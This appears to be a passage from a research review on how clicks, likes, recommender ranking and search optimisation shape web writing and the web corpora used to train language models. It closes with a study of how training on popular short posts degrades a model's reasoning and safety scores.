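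Aubin Le Quéré and Matias suspected that the results conflicted because researchers had sorted headlines into just two kinds. Psychologists have found that people are most curious about a trivia question when they are about half sure of the answer. Someone who knows nothing may not care, and someone who already knows the answer has no reason to look. If headlines work similarly, making one vaguer should increase clicks only when it starts out too informative.

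To test this, they scored headlines for concreteness, or how easily a reader can picture what the words refer to. On their scale, which runs up to 5, "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" scores 1.62. A headline's score is the average for its words, with names of people, places and organisations counted as 5. They then compared headlines within 8,977 Upworthy experiments.

| Average concreteness of the headlines in a test | Share of tests | Effect of a more concrete headline |
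|---|---|---|
| Below 2.58 | 8.7% | More clicks |
| 2.58 to 3.06 | About 40% | No clear effect |
| Above 3.06 | 50.9% | Fewer clicks |

The effects were small even at the extremes. In the vaguest tests, the model predicts a click rate of 0.91% for a fairly concrete headline and 0.86% for a fairly vague one. In the most concrete tests, it predicts 1.06% for the concrete headline and 1.17% for the vague one.

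So vagueness does not reliably win clicks, though half of Upworthy's tests were in the range where a vaguer headline did better. Upworthy was famous for clickbait, and its readers may have liked vague headlines more than most people do. Concreteness is also an imperfect measure of how much a headline withholds. The headline about nine ways to find a puncture mentions a bike shop and a sink, which are easy to picture, but leaves out what a cyclist wants to know.

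A successful headline style may also become less effective over time. Click rates at Upworthy fell substantially between 2013 and 2015, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that its headlines worked best while they were new to readers. The site's layout and visitors also changed over that period, so the loss of novelty may not fully explain the decline.

### Two decades of headlines

Other publishers copied Upworthy's style, which a publisher can do without running any tests. Tests on a single site can't measure how far this adaptation went. Nickl and colleagues looked for its effects in about 40 million English-language headlines. About 9 million came from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Times of India* and ABC News Australia, from 2000 onwards. The rest came from News on the Web, a collection that starts in 2010 and covers sites in 20 countries.

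Headlines grew by roughly a quarter of a word each year, which would add about five words over two decades. They became more likely to contain a verb, a pronoun or a question word such as "why". Negative headlines became more common and positive ones less common. In 2000 about half of *New York Times* headlines were noun phrases, such as "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers", but these later became less common. On many of these measures, news headlines became more like Upworthy's and less like the titles of scientific papers.

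Nickl and colleagues could partly rule out two simpler explanations:

- **A different mix of outlets.** News on the Web draws heavily on some outlets in one year and not at all in another. In the full collection, headlines that are complete sentences became more common until 2018 and then less common. Among outlets that contributed at least 500 headlines every year, they simply became more common, so the later decline probably came from the changing mix. The general trends also appeared within individual newspapers, and in outlets of both higher and lower journalistic quality.
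- **A different mix of subjects.** The same general trends appeared across sections of the *New York Times*, such as sport and world news, so a shift from one section to another can't explain them.

The second check doesn't rule out changes in the news itself. Grimmer world events would lead to more negative headlines in a newspaper's world section even if nobody counted clicks. Such changes are less likely to explain the rise in pronouns and question words, which depend more on how an editor phrases a story than on what happened.

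Headline style may also have changed for reasons other than clicks. Online headlines don't have to fit a printed column, written English may have become more conversational, and editors imitate each other. In one earlier experiment that Nickl and colleagues cite, journalists who rewrote headlines for online readers made them longer, even though this didn't affect the click rate. Nickl and colleagues think it reasonable to see the trends as adaptation to the online environment, but their data can't show how much of it was due to clicks, because the effect of publication year includes everything that changed over time.

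### The text below the headline

Headline tests change a small part of each page. A 15-word headline on a 600-word article is about 2.4% of the text. At both Upworthy and the *Washington Post*, every version of a headline led to the same article. Some Upworthy packages included a short excerpt, but the tests did not vary the article's first sentence, which readers saw only after clicking.

Headline testing is less worrying for a quantilizer's designer than search optimization, which can change what an article covers and how it is organized. If the puncture story explains how to use washing-up liquid, the instructions are the same under either headline. A model trained on the page might learn to write teasing titles, but its training text would still describe what the people at the bicycle shop did.

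Clicks can still affect the body of an article indirectly. An editor who learns that readers open stories about punctures may commission more of them. A writer who has withheld the answer in the headline may also delay it in the opening paragraphs to keep people reading. Headline tests can't measure either effect, because they start only after someone has chosen and written the story.

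## How likes and recommender systems train writers

Editors learn from headline tests which wording gets clicks. On social platforms, everyone who posts gets similar feedback from counts of likes, shares, comments and views. These counts depend partly on how widely the platform's recommender system shows each post.

### The loop between ranking and writing

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe how Twitter ranked tweets in April 2023. Its system predicted ten kinds of reaction from each user, such as sharing a tweet, replying to it, or lingering on it for at least two minutes. A platform can combine such predictions into a score for each post:

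score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Each P is the predicted probability of a reaction, and each w is a weight the platform chooses. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the user's feed.

The weights a ranking algorithm gives to predicted likes and replies can matter more than the predictions themselves. Twitter (now X) published some of its ranking code in 2023. It gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026).

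Suppose a cyclist writes two posts. One explains how to patch an inner tube, and the platform predicts that 5% of people will like it and 0.2% will reply. The other says that anyone who can't mend a puncture shouldn't ride a bicycle, and the platform predicts that 2% will like it and 2% will reply. If the platform gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 27, the first post scores about 0.10 and the second 0.56.

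The platform might then show the first post to 1,000 people and the second to 5,000. If the predictions are right, the first gets 50 likes and the second gets 100. The cyclist sees these totals and reasonably concludes that people preferred the second post, although 5% of readers liked the first and only 2% liked the second. He writes more posts like the second one, adapting to the weights without knowing what they are, and the platform uses the reactions to improve its predictions.

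Psychologists have compared this process to reinforcement learning, in which an animal or a program learns by trial and error to do what brings rewards. They have tested the comparison mainly on how often people post, and less on what they post.

### Likes and how often people post

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, adapted a theory about rats pressing a lever for food. Posting in quick succession takes effort, while waiting delays the next batch of likes. In a simple version of this tradeoff, a gap of length τ between posts costs

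C/τ + Rτ,

where C measures how much the person minds the effort and R is the average rate of likes. The cost is lowest when τ = √(C/R). Someone who starts getting likes at four times the old rate should therefore wait half as long between posts.

The researchers fitted a fuller model, in which people update their expectations after each post, to more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the others used three discussion forums on men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter when the estimated rate of likes was high than when it was low. On the forums, it was between 8% and 18% shorter. This learning model fitted about 70% of the Instagram users better than a model in which likes make no difference.

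These data alone can't show that the likes caused the faster posting. A gardener whose roses are in bloom has more to photograph and probably gets more likes too. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. The researchers gave each post between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. Gaps between posts were 10.9% longer in the half with fewer likes. So likes do affect behaviour, but roughly tripling them changed posting speed by only about a tenth.

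Habit also affects how often people post. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, compared seven models on the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. The best models combined learning from likes with a tendency to keep posting at the usual pace. Frequent posters relied more on habit than infrequent ones. The typical user averaged about one like per post, so many people had little feedback to learn from.

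Larger rewards may have longer-lasting effects. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024) compares Reddit users who received a very high score with users who received gold, an award from another user. Most effects of gold disappeared within two weeks, while a high score seemed to affect later upvotes and engagement for longer. This may be because their next posts also scored well, which renewed the reward.

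Posting speed affects the makeup of a corpus even if nobody's style changes. A writer whose gaps between posts are 18% shorter produces about 22% more posts. If two people used to post equally often and only one speeds up by this much, her share of their combined posts rises from 50% to 55%.

### Likes and what people write

The best evidence that likes change content concerns moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise outrage, then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of these people had tweeted about the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh, and the rest about a passenger forcibly removed from a United Airlines plane.

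When a user's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual, they expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. The researchers adjusted for the user's follower count, the number of tweets that day, recent outrage, and the feedback on other tweets. For someone who writes ten outraged tweets a day, the increase is less than a third of a tweet.

Brady and colleagues argue that these small effects can add up over time. That is plausible, but they measured a change from one day to the next, and the effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer. These people may have already learned most of what they could from likes, in which case the total effect is larger than 2–3% but doesn't keep growing.

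Two experiments with 120 people each tested cause and effect. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from an invented network. For one group, nine of the tweets expressed outrage, and for the other, all 12 were neutral. Participants then chose 30 times between posting a tweet that expressed outrage and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect likes.

In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes in both groups, and both groups chose them more often as the session went on. The group that had seen outraged tweets strongly preferred them from the first choice, before getting any likes, and learned less from the likes afterwards. In the second experiment, the group with the neutral network earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those instead. Likes can therefore make people calmer if calm posts earn them.

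The researchers asked participants to maximize likes by choosing among tweets that other people had written. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn from likes, but not how much they care about them in ordinary life. The participants' first choices also show that a writer can adapt without any reward, by copying what seems normal. On Twitter itself, too, users in more politically extreme networks expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, and responded less to likes.

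Gurjar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied much larger rewards in *Effect of Popularity Shocks on User Behavior*. They collected 18.9 million posts by 30,969 people on an unnamed video and image sharing platform. For each person, they looked for the first day with at least 50 times the usual number of views and at least 1.5 million more views than usual.

People posted more often after their first viral day, though the increase soon faded. Their captions also became more like the viral one. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity to the viral day's captions was 0.625 in the week before and 0.714 in the week after. The difference was smaller over 30 days, with 0.656 before and 0.699 after.

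The obvious explanation is that creators imitate their own success, but they may also have planned similar videos beforehand. For example, if the first video in a dancer's new series goes viral, her later captions will resemble that video's caption because she had already planned the rest of the series. The researchers also compared only the captions, so they may have missed changes in the videos.

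The extra attention rarely lasted. Views fell below a tenth of the viral day's level within five days for half of the users, and within 39 days for 90%. They fell more slowly for people who stayed close to the subject of the viral post, but faster for people whose successive posts were very similar to each other. The audience apparently preferred varied posts on one subject, and many publishers fill their websites with the same kind of material.

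Learning theory is worse at explaining how people respond to disapproval. Lindström and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people whose posts got bad ratings then wrote worse ones, so a platform can't assume that downvotes will lead writers to improve.

### What the feed shows more of

If writers respond to reach, the kinds of posts a ranking algorithm favours can influence what they write. An audit from early 2023, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, found that tweets without any likes appeared about 88% less often than they would have without the algorithm.

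To study tweet content, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users in February 2023. One set held the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the other held the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Comparing the sets separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of the user's choice of whom to follow. The users rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

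The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings varied in the chronological set. A positive number means the ranked tweets scored higher.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. They made readers feel somewhat worse about their political opponents, though readers also felt slightly happier.

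The last row of the table matters most to anyone who treats engagement as a measure of what people want. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. But when users were asked, they only slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. A corpus that favours engaging text therefore doesn't necessarily favour text its readers would endorse.

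Asking people what they want has a drawback too. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, the journal version of the study, includes a simulated feed of the tweets each person said they wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common.

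Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap in the feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. A language model rated posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and the researchers compared the ratings with each user's stated values. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their values moderately well (an average correlation of 0.30), but the values that the ranking amplified correlated negatively with the users' own (−0.15). This correlation was clearly negative for Democrats (−0.23) and close to zero for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study, it was slightly positive for Republicans.

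Replies may explain part of this. People mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that didn't. A system that gives replies a high weight would then show Democrats more of those posts. The engagement data came from only 149 people, so Epstein and colleagues present this as a possible mechanism that still needs a causal test.

In a field experiment reported in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to either the ranked feed or the chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement and moved opinions in a conservative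 direction, but switching the other way had no comparable effect.

This asymmetry may be partly because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching it off. Gauthier and colleagues also found that the algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional news media. So a journalist who wanted to reach readers on X in 2023 had some reason to write more like an activist, although the experiment didn't test whether any journalists did.

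Experiments that change the feeds of a few thousand readers can hardly detect whether writers adapt, because nearly everyone else on the platform still has the old feed and writers' incentives stay the same. Milli and colleagues raise this point about an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which found no significant effect on how hostile people felt towards the other political side.

### A model of writers' incentives

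Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, use game theory to work out how writers would respond to an engagement ranking. Their model has two kinds of effort. Quality increases engagement and makes a piece better for the reader. Gaming, such as sensational wording, also increases engagement but makes the piece worse. The game has four steps:

1. Each writer chooses how much quality and gaming to put into one piece.
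2. A reader arrives, with a certain tolerance for gaming.
3. The platform recommends the piece with the highest engagement score, leaving out any that would be worse for this reader than doing something else.
4. The reader reads it, and its writer earns 1 point. All writers pay for their effort, whether or not anyone reads the result.

Let q be quality and g gaming. In the paper's main example,

engagement = q + g,
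writer's cost = q + γg,
reader's benefit = q − g/t + α.

Here t is the reader's tolerance, and γ, which is below 1, is the effort that gaming takes relative to quality. α is how much more the reader benefits from a piece written without effort than from doing something else, which has a benefit of zero.

Suppose t = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0.1. A unit of gaming takes a tenth as much effort as a unit of quality, so a writer who wants more engagement starts with gaming. Once g reaches 1, the reader's benefit falls to zero, and more gaming alone would drive the reader away. To increase engagement further, the writer must add one unit of quality for every additional unit of gaming.

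| Gaming | Quality | Engagement | Writer's cost | Reader's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.98 | 0 |

Gaming and quality can rise together because good reporting gives readers a reason to put up with a sensational headline, so the writer can use a more sensational one without losing them. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all readers have the same tolerance for gaming, and gaming takes effort, then in any equilibrium a piece with more gaming than another has at least as much quality.

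In equilibrium, writers choose at random among pieces like those in the table, because a rival could narrowly beat any predictable choice. With two writers and the same numbers, the formulas give these averages for three ranking rules.

| The platform recommends | Quality of the piece read | Reader's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The highest engagement | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| A random acceptable piece | 0 | 1 |
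| The highest quality | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Under random recommendation, effort doesn't attract readers, so writers make no effort and readers get pieces worth 1 each. Engagement ranking produces much better reporting, but writers' gaming cancels nearly all the benefit. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when readers have the same tolerance, engagement ranking leaves them worse off than random recommendation does whenever α is above zero.

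If α is zero or negative, both rules leave readers with no benefit. A variant of the model with two kinds of readers can favour either rule. So the case against engagement ranking depends a good deal on whether people enjoy posts that nobody worked hard on. They might enjoy a friend's holiday photo, but probably not an unresearched article about vaccines.

The model also implies, strangely, that platforms can lower the quality of what people read by making gaming harder. If γ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in the example, that quality falls from an average of 0.52 to 0.14. Writers still need gaming to win, and because it takes more effort, they have less left for quality. Changing the rule would help more, but the rule that rewards only quality is an ideal, since platforms can't observe quality directly.

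Readers in the model know how much gaming a piece contains before they open it. Clickbait works partly because real readers don't know this, so they may lose more than they gain from reading it.

Immorlica and colleagues checked their prediction against Twitter data collected by Milli and colleagues. Tweets that readers rated as angrier had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. The test used anger as a measure of gaming and likes as a measure of quality. This is weak support for the prediction, because likes are themselves a form of engagement and an angry tweet might attract them without being any better.

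If the prediction is right, developers who filter a corpus for well-researched, well-written pages might also select for pages that use many tricks to hold attention. In the table, a filter that kept only pieces with a quality of at least 0.5 would keep the two with the most gaming.

### How the pressure reaches crawled pages

Public crawls don't directly capture most posts on Facebook, Instagram and X, because these platforms block crawlers or require a login. But publishers and bloggers also write to attract readers from social media, and crawlers can copy their articles from ordinary websites.

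The best-documented case followed a January 2018 change to Facebook's ranking, which the company said was meant to encourage "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. In 2021 Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz used internal company documents to describe the system in the *Wall Street Journal*. A like was worth 1 point, a share without added text 5, and a substantial comment 30.

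Later in 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive articles. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that almost all white people are guilty of saying, which drew about 16,000 comments on Facebook, many from people who objected to it or argued about race. BuzzFeed's articles about self-care and animals had trouble finding an audience. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to make bad content or accept poor results.

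After Facebook changed a formula on its platform, a publisher felt pressure to change what it put on its own website. A crawler that copied the BuzzFeed list would get the text without the comments or any other sign of why such articles had become worth writing. Someone studying the corpus later might take a rise in such articles as evidence that Americans had become more interested in arguing about race.

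Hagey and Horwitz also reported that political parties in Europe had told Facebook they were changing their posts. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Writers rarely explain so directly why their writing changed. But politicians have a motive to blame Facebook for negative campaigning, and Peretti had a commercial interest in getting the ranking changed.

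Text can also reach a crawl from social platforms in other ways:

- **Quotations.** News sites quote or embed posts in their articles. Journalists are more likely to notice a post that has already spread widely, so the quoted posts are mostly ones that did well in the feed.
- **Links.** A page that spreads on social media can pick up links from blogs and forums, which help crawlers find it.
- **Open forums.** Many discussion forums show like counts and also allow crawlers. When Lindström and colleagues added text posts from their fashion and gardening forums to the analysis, they found the same pattern of faster posting after more likes. A crawl of such a forum therefore contains extra posts from members during the periods when other members were rewarding them.

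## How much of this text reaches corpora, and what models learn from it

Common Crawl copies only a very small part of the web. It uses links, including those from blogs and forums, to find pages and to decide which sites to visit and how many pages to take from each. Marketers also try to collect links, so search optimization can also affect which text enters corpora before any developer filters it.

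### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer. In its early years the organisation depended on lists of addresses that other companies donated. The donations dwindled, and since 2017 Common Crawl has relied almost entirely on harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links a reader would have to follow to reach a site from other sites. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* gives the formula:

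H(v) = Σ 1/d(v, u), summed over all other sites u,

where d(v, u) is the number of links on the shortest path between the two. A site that links directly to v adds 1 to its score, a site two steps away adds 1/2, and a site three steps away adds 1/3.

In *URL seeds?* (2024), a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list, an engineer describes the crawl as a stratified sample. Each registered domain, such as bbc.co.uk, is one stratum, and its centrality rank sets how many of its pages the crawler takes. A newspaper might therefore have thousands of pages in a monthly crawl, while a hobbyist's little-known domain might have two or none. The crawler also gives priority to new addresses and to ones it hasn't visited for a while.

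The director told Baack that a crawl ten times as large would reach lower-ranked pages and contain more junk. That is probably true, but the lower-ranked pages also include useful ones, such as the hobbyist's guide to punctures. Common Crawl otherwise avoids judging content, on the grounds that a researcher studying hate speech, for example, needs pages that others would remove. It makes an exception for spam because networks of interlinked junk pages can trap a crawler. Staff watch for these networks and intervene by hand.

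Common Crawl notes that highly ranked domains also tend to be underrepresented, partly because some owners block its crawler, as the *New York Times* does for most of its pages, and partly because Common Crawl tries not to overload servers. This limits how far the most popular sites can dominate a crawl, but it doesn't make the crawl more likely to include sites that nobody links to.

### Links as a target

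Harmonic centrality is fairly hard to inflate by registering many domains. Suppose 60 million domains can reach a newspaper's site in three steps. If the newspaper links to a bicycle shop that previously had no links, all 60 million can reach the shop in four steps, which adds 15 million to its score. A rival who registers 500 domains and links them all to his own shop adds only 500, because no one else links to those domains. Common Crawl warns that spammers can use this kind of link farm to inflate PageRank, the older measure, and considers harmonic centrality harder to manipulate.

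The same arithmetic makes one link from a well-connected site very valuable. Search optimizers have sought such links for years to rise in Google's results, and some now seek them with AI in mind. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026) describes a free tool for looking up the centrality rank of about 18 million domains. Site owners use it to compare themselves with competitors and decide which sites to seek links from.

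Burns, who works for Common Crawl and in search optimization at the software company Intuit, argues that sites with higher centrality make up more of the training data because they are crawled more often and so appear in more monthly archives. But developers normally delete repeat copies, so capturing the same page every month adds little. Higher centrality still helps because the crawler takes more different pages from the site.

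No one has measured how much of a crawl was included because someone arranged links to it. Other sites may link to a good page because of its quality, because its owner asked them to, or for both reasons.

### What a crawl contains before and after filtering

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed count of the kinds of page that survive. They defined 24 formats and 24 topics and used Meta's large language model Llama-3.1-405B to label a sample of pages. They then trained a much smaller model to label a whole corpus of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl. On pages where the large model was confident, the two models agreed on the format 92% of the time.

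They also looked at how FineWeb-Edu's filter for educational value and DCLM's quality filter change the mix of text in the corpus. Each filter kept roughly the top 15%.

| Format | Before the quality filter | After FineWeb-Edu's filter | After DCLM's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News article | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
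| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Listicle (an article in the form of a list) | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Spam and adverts | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

The 2.2% "before" figure was measured after deduplication and rules against noisy pages had already reduced 1.6 trillion tokens to 200 billion. Those steps presumably removed a lot of spam, and the 2.2% is what they missed.

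Both filters remove an unusually large share of the text on pages that openly sell something. Overall, 15% of the corpus survived, but the figures imply that only about 5% of the text on product pages passed FineWeb-Edu's filter and about 4% passed DCLM's. Listicles survived at close to the average rate. Tutorials did much better, with 28% of their text passing one filter and 21% passing the other.

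This is roughly the result a search optimizer would want. Demand Media's article on making butterflies for cakes would count as a tutorial, and the headphone review would probably count as a listicle after its author rewrote it to rank in search. The labels describe what a page looks like, not why someone wrote it. Some of the 22.9% labelled as personal blogs may also exist mainly for their affiliate links, although the size of that category is encouraging for anyone who wants ordinary people's writing in the data.

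A separate classification gives a similar figure for openly commercial text. It sorts text by register, the linguistic term for a kind of text defined by its situation and purpose, such as a recipe, a sermon or an advert. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports automatic register labels for a large web collection. In the English part, 10.8% was "informational persuasion", which covers advertisements and commercial sites, 6.5% was interactive discussion, and only 1.8% was instructions.

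Overt selling seems to make up around a tenth of an English web corpus before quality filtering, and perhaps a twentieth or less afterwards. The share that writers shaped for search or clicks without overtly selling anything is unknown, but it is almost certainly larger because it includes some tutorials, listicles, reviews, blogs and news.

### Why the filters miss it

Wettig and colleagues also tested how much of a quality filter's benefit comes from the mix of topics and formats it selects. They reproduced each filter's mix by drawing pages at random within each combination of topic and format. The imitation contained the same share of, say, science tutorials as the filter's selection, but the individual tutorials were chosen at random. A model trained on the imitation of FineWeb-Edu's selection got 84% of the improvement that the real filter gave, compared with 35% for DCLM's filter.

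FineWeb-Edu's filter therefore works largely by favouring certain kinds of page. A content farm that publishes science tutorials benefits from this as much as a physics teacher does. DCLM's filter depends more on the individual page, but its training examples include popular Reddit answers, whose style a commercial writer can also imitate.

Blacklists of web addresses and deduplication don't close this gap, because a well-known site such as eHow can publish several differently worded articles on the same question. A classifier like the one in Gao's experiments may even favour commercial pages that use a newspaper's vocabulary.

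Some newer tools target commercial influence directly. *propella-1* (2026) describes a labelling model with a five-level scale for "commercial bias". The bottom level covers text with no promotional language, the middle level includes company blogs with useful information, and the top level is pure marketing. A developer could use this scale to remove far more promotional text than a general quality score does, but it would miss a neutral page that exists only because an algorithm picked its subject.

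### Machine-translated pages

Automatically translating existing pages is one of the easiest ways to produce web text. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) took sentences from 32 Common Crawl archives from December 2017 to February 2020 and grouped those that were translations of each other. This gave 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, and 57.1% of the sentences belonged to groups with three or more languages.

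That figure is a share of translated sentences, not of all text on the web. Only 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had any translation.

The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations were. The average score on an automatic measure of quality fell from 74.5 for sentences in two languages to 68.3 for those in eight or more. Thompson and colleagues take this as strong evidence that machines produced most of the translations of sentences that appeared in many languages. English sentences that appeared in many languages were also shorter, at about 60 characters compared with 104.

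Researchers asked professional linguists to sort 10,000 English sentences by topic. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of the sentences that appeared in two languages and 40.1% of those that appeared in eight or more. The researchers then looked up 100 sentences from this topic online. Most came from articles that took little expertise or effort to write, on subjects such as deciding to be happy, being taken more seriously at work, and six tips for new boat owners.

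They conclude that someone probably wrote these articles in English to earn advertising money, then machine-translated them into many languages for the same reason. The conclusion about money rests on the 100 sentences and a reasonable guess about motives. The crawl may also exaggerate the amount of translation, because the crawler follows links and pages often link to their own versions in other languages.

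Machine translation adds little to the problem of content farms in English, but it is a much more serious problem for languages with little text online. In the ten smallest languages in the collection, a translated sentence existed in 8.6 languages on average, and Thompson and colleagues argue that machine translation makes up a large part of all web text in such languages. A corpus in one of them could contain the six tips for boat owners even if no speaker of the language thought they were worth writing down. AI-written pages in recent crawls are another source of text made for traffic.

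This kind of text is at least easier to detect than a well-written listicle. The makers of another collection told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules for filtering out the output of common translation plugins removed most of the translated text they had gathered in smaller languages. Thompson and colleagues also suggest treating a sentence as suspect if it appears in many languages.

### Text from outside the crawl

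Developers usually add individually chosen sources. Baack mentions Wikipedia, scientific papers, and the out-of-copyright books of Project Gutenberg, and many corpora also include computer code. Search and social feeds have little influence on most of this material. For example, Victorian novels were written before search engines existed, and code has to run whether or not anyone clicks on it.

Books, scientific papers and code are subject to their own pressures. Novelists want sales, scientists want citations, and the Pile selected code by its GitHub stars. But people with different tastes judge each of these sources, so a corpus that mixes them with web pages is less likely to have one bias throughout.

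How much other sources dilute the web text is unclear. Common Crawl has estimated that it supplies 70–90% of the training tokens for nearly all large language models, but it gave this estimate to a British government consultation on copyright, where it had good reason to stress its own importance. The largest companies also run their own crawlers and often don't disclose what they train on. Developers commonly repeat books and Wikipedia several times during training, so these sources can influence a model more than their size suggests.

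### Training models on popular posts

What a model learns from engaging text is a separate matter from how much of it there is. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested this with posts from Twitter, using two definitions of junk:

- **Engagement.** Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, shares, replies and quotes in total. Control posts had more than 100 tokens and no reactions at all.
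- **Style and content.** GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted posts into junk and high quality. Junk included clickbait wording, exaggerated claims, conspiracy theories and boasts about an enviable life. Its labels matched those of human judges 76% of the time.

Each set had about 1.2 million tokens. The researchers further trained four models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on junk posts, control posts, or a mixture. They then gave every model the same short training in following instructions, so that failures would be less likely to come from forgetting how to answer questions.

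The table shows results for Llama 3 8B under the engagement definition. The science questions are at school level, and the model was told to reason step by step. The second test requires finding and combining information in long texts. In the last column, a higher number means the model complied more with harmful requests.

| Training posts | Science questions | Long texts | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
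| None (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| 0% junk | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

More junk generally did more damage, so the damage is less likely to be an accident of one training run. With the style definition, the science score stayed at about 77 when up to 80% of the posts were junk and the rest were better, then fell to 67.7 for pure junk. The number of reactions combined with length was therefore a better guide to harm than a language model's rating of the text.

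Llama 3 8B was the most sensitive of the four models. Training on pure junk instead of control posts lowered its score on the science questions by 14.9 points, compared with between 3.9 and 6.7 points for the others. Qwen3 4B, the newest, lost less than a point on long texts.

The personality results deserve more doubt. On a multiple-choice test of personality traits, Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on junk posts, but it also rose to 39.7 after training on control posts. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.3 with control posts and 1.1 with junk. These results are weak evidence that popular writing makes models callous, because the large increase appeared in only one model and control posts produced an increase about half as large.

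Xing and colleagues found that the junk-trained model gave no reasoning in 84% of its wrong answers to the science questions. The other models also gave none in over 70% of theirs. A model trained on posts of fewer than 30 tokens might well learn to be brief.

### Popularity without shortness

The engagement definition combines popularity with length, so the main experiment can't separate their effects. Xing and colleagues therefore trained Llama 3 8B on sets that differed in only one of the two. The table gives the score after training on junk posts minus the score after training on control posts.

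| How junk differed from control | Science questions | Long texts | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
| Popularity only | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
| Both | −14.9 | −18.7 | +20.8 |

Popularity damaged reasoning more than length did. This is the study's most relevant result for engagement thresholds, because a developer who filters by likes is selecting for popularity. Good writing in the control posts can't explain the result, since nobody had reacted to those posts and, in the main experiment, 14.1% of them were exact duplicates, compared with 5.1% of the junk posts.

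Length accounts for most of the increase in harmful compliance, and popularity alone added only 6.4 points. The evidence that popular posts make a model less safe is much weaker than the evidence that they make it worse at science questions, though a quantilizer's designer would care more about safety.

It isn't clear why popularity matters. In the main experiment, the popular posts were shorter and angrier than the control posts and had about three times the negative sentiment, but their vocabulary was just as varied. Posts with over 500 reactions probably also come mostly from accounts with many followers, and may concern different subjects. Xing and colleagues did not match the sets by topic, and say they can't separate the effects of particular kinds of content.

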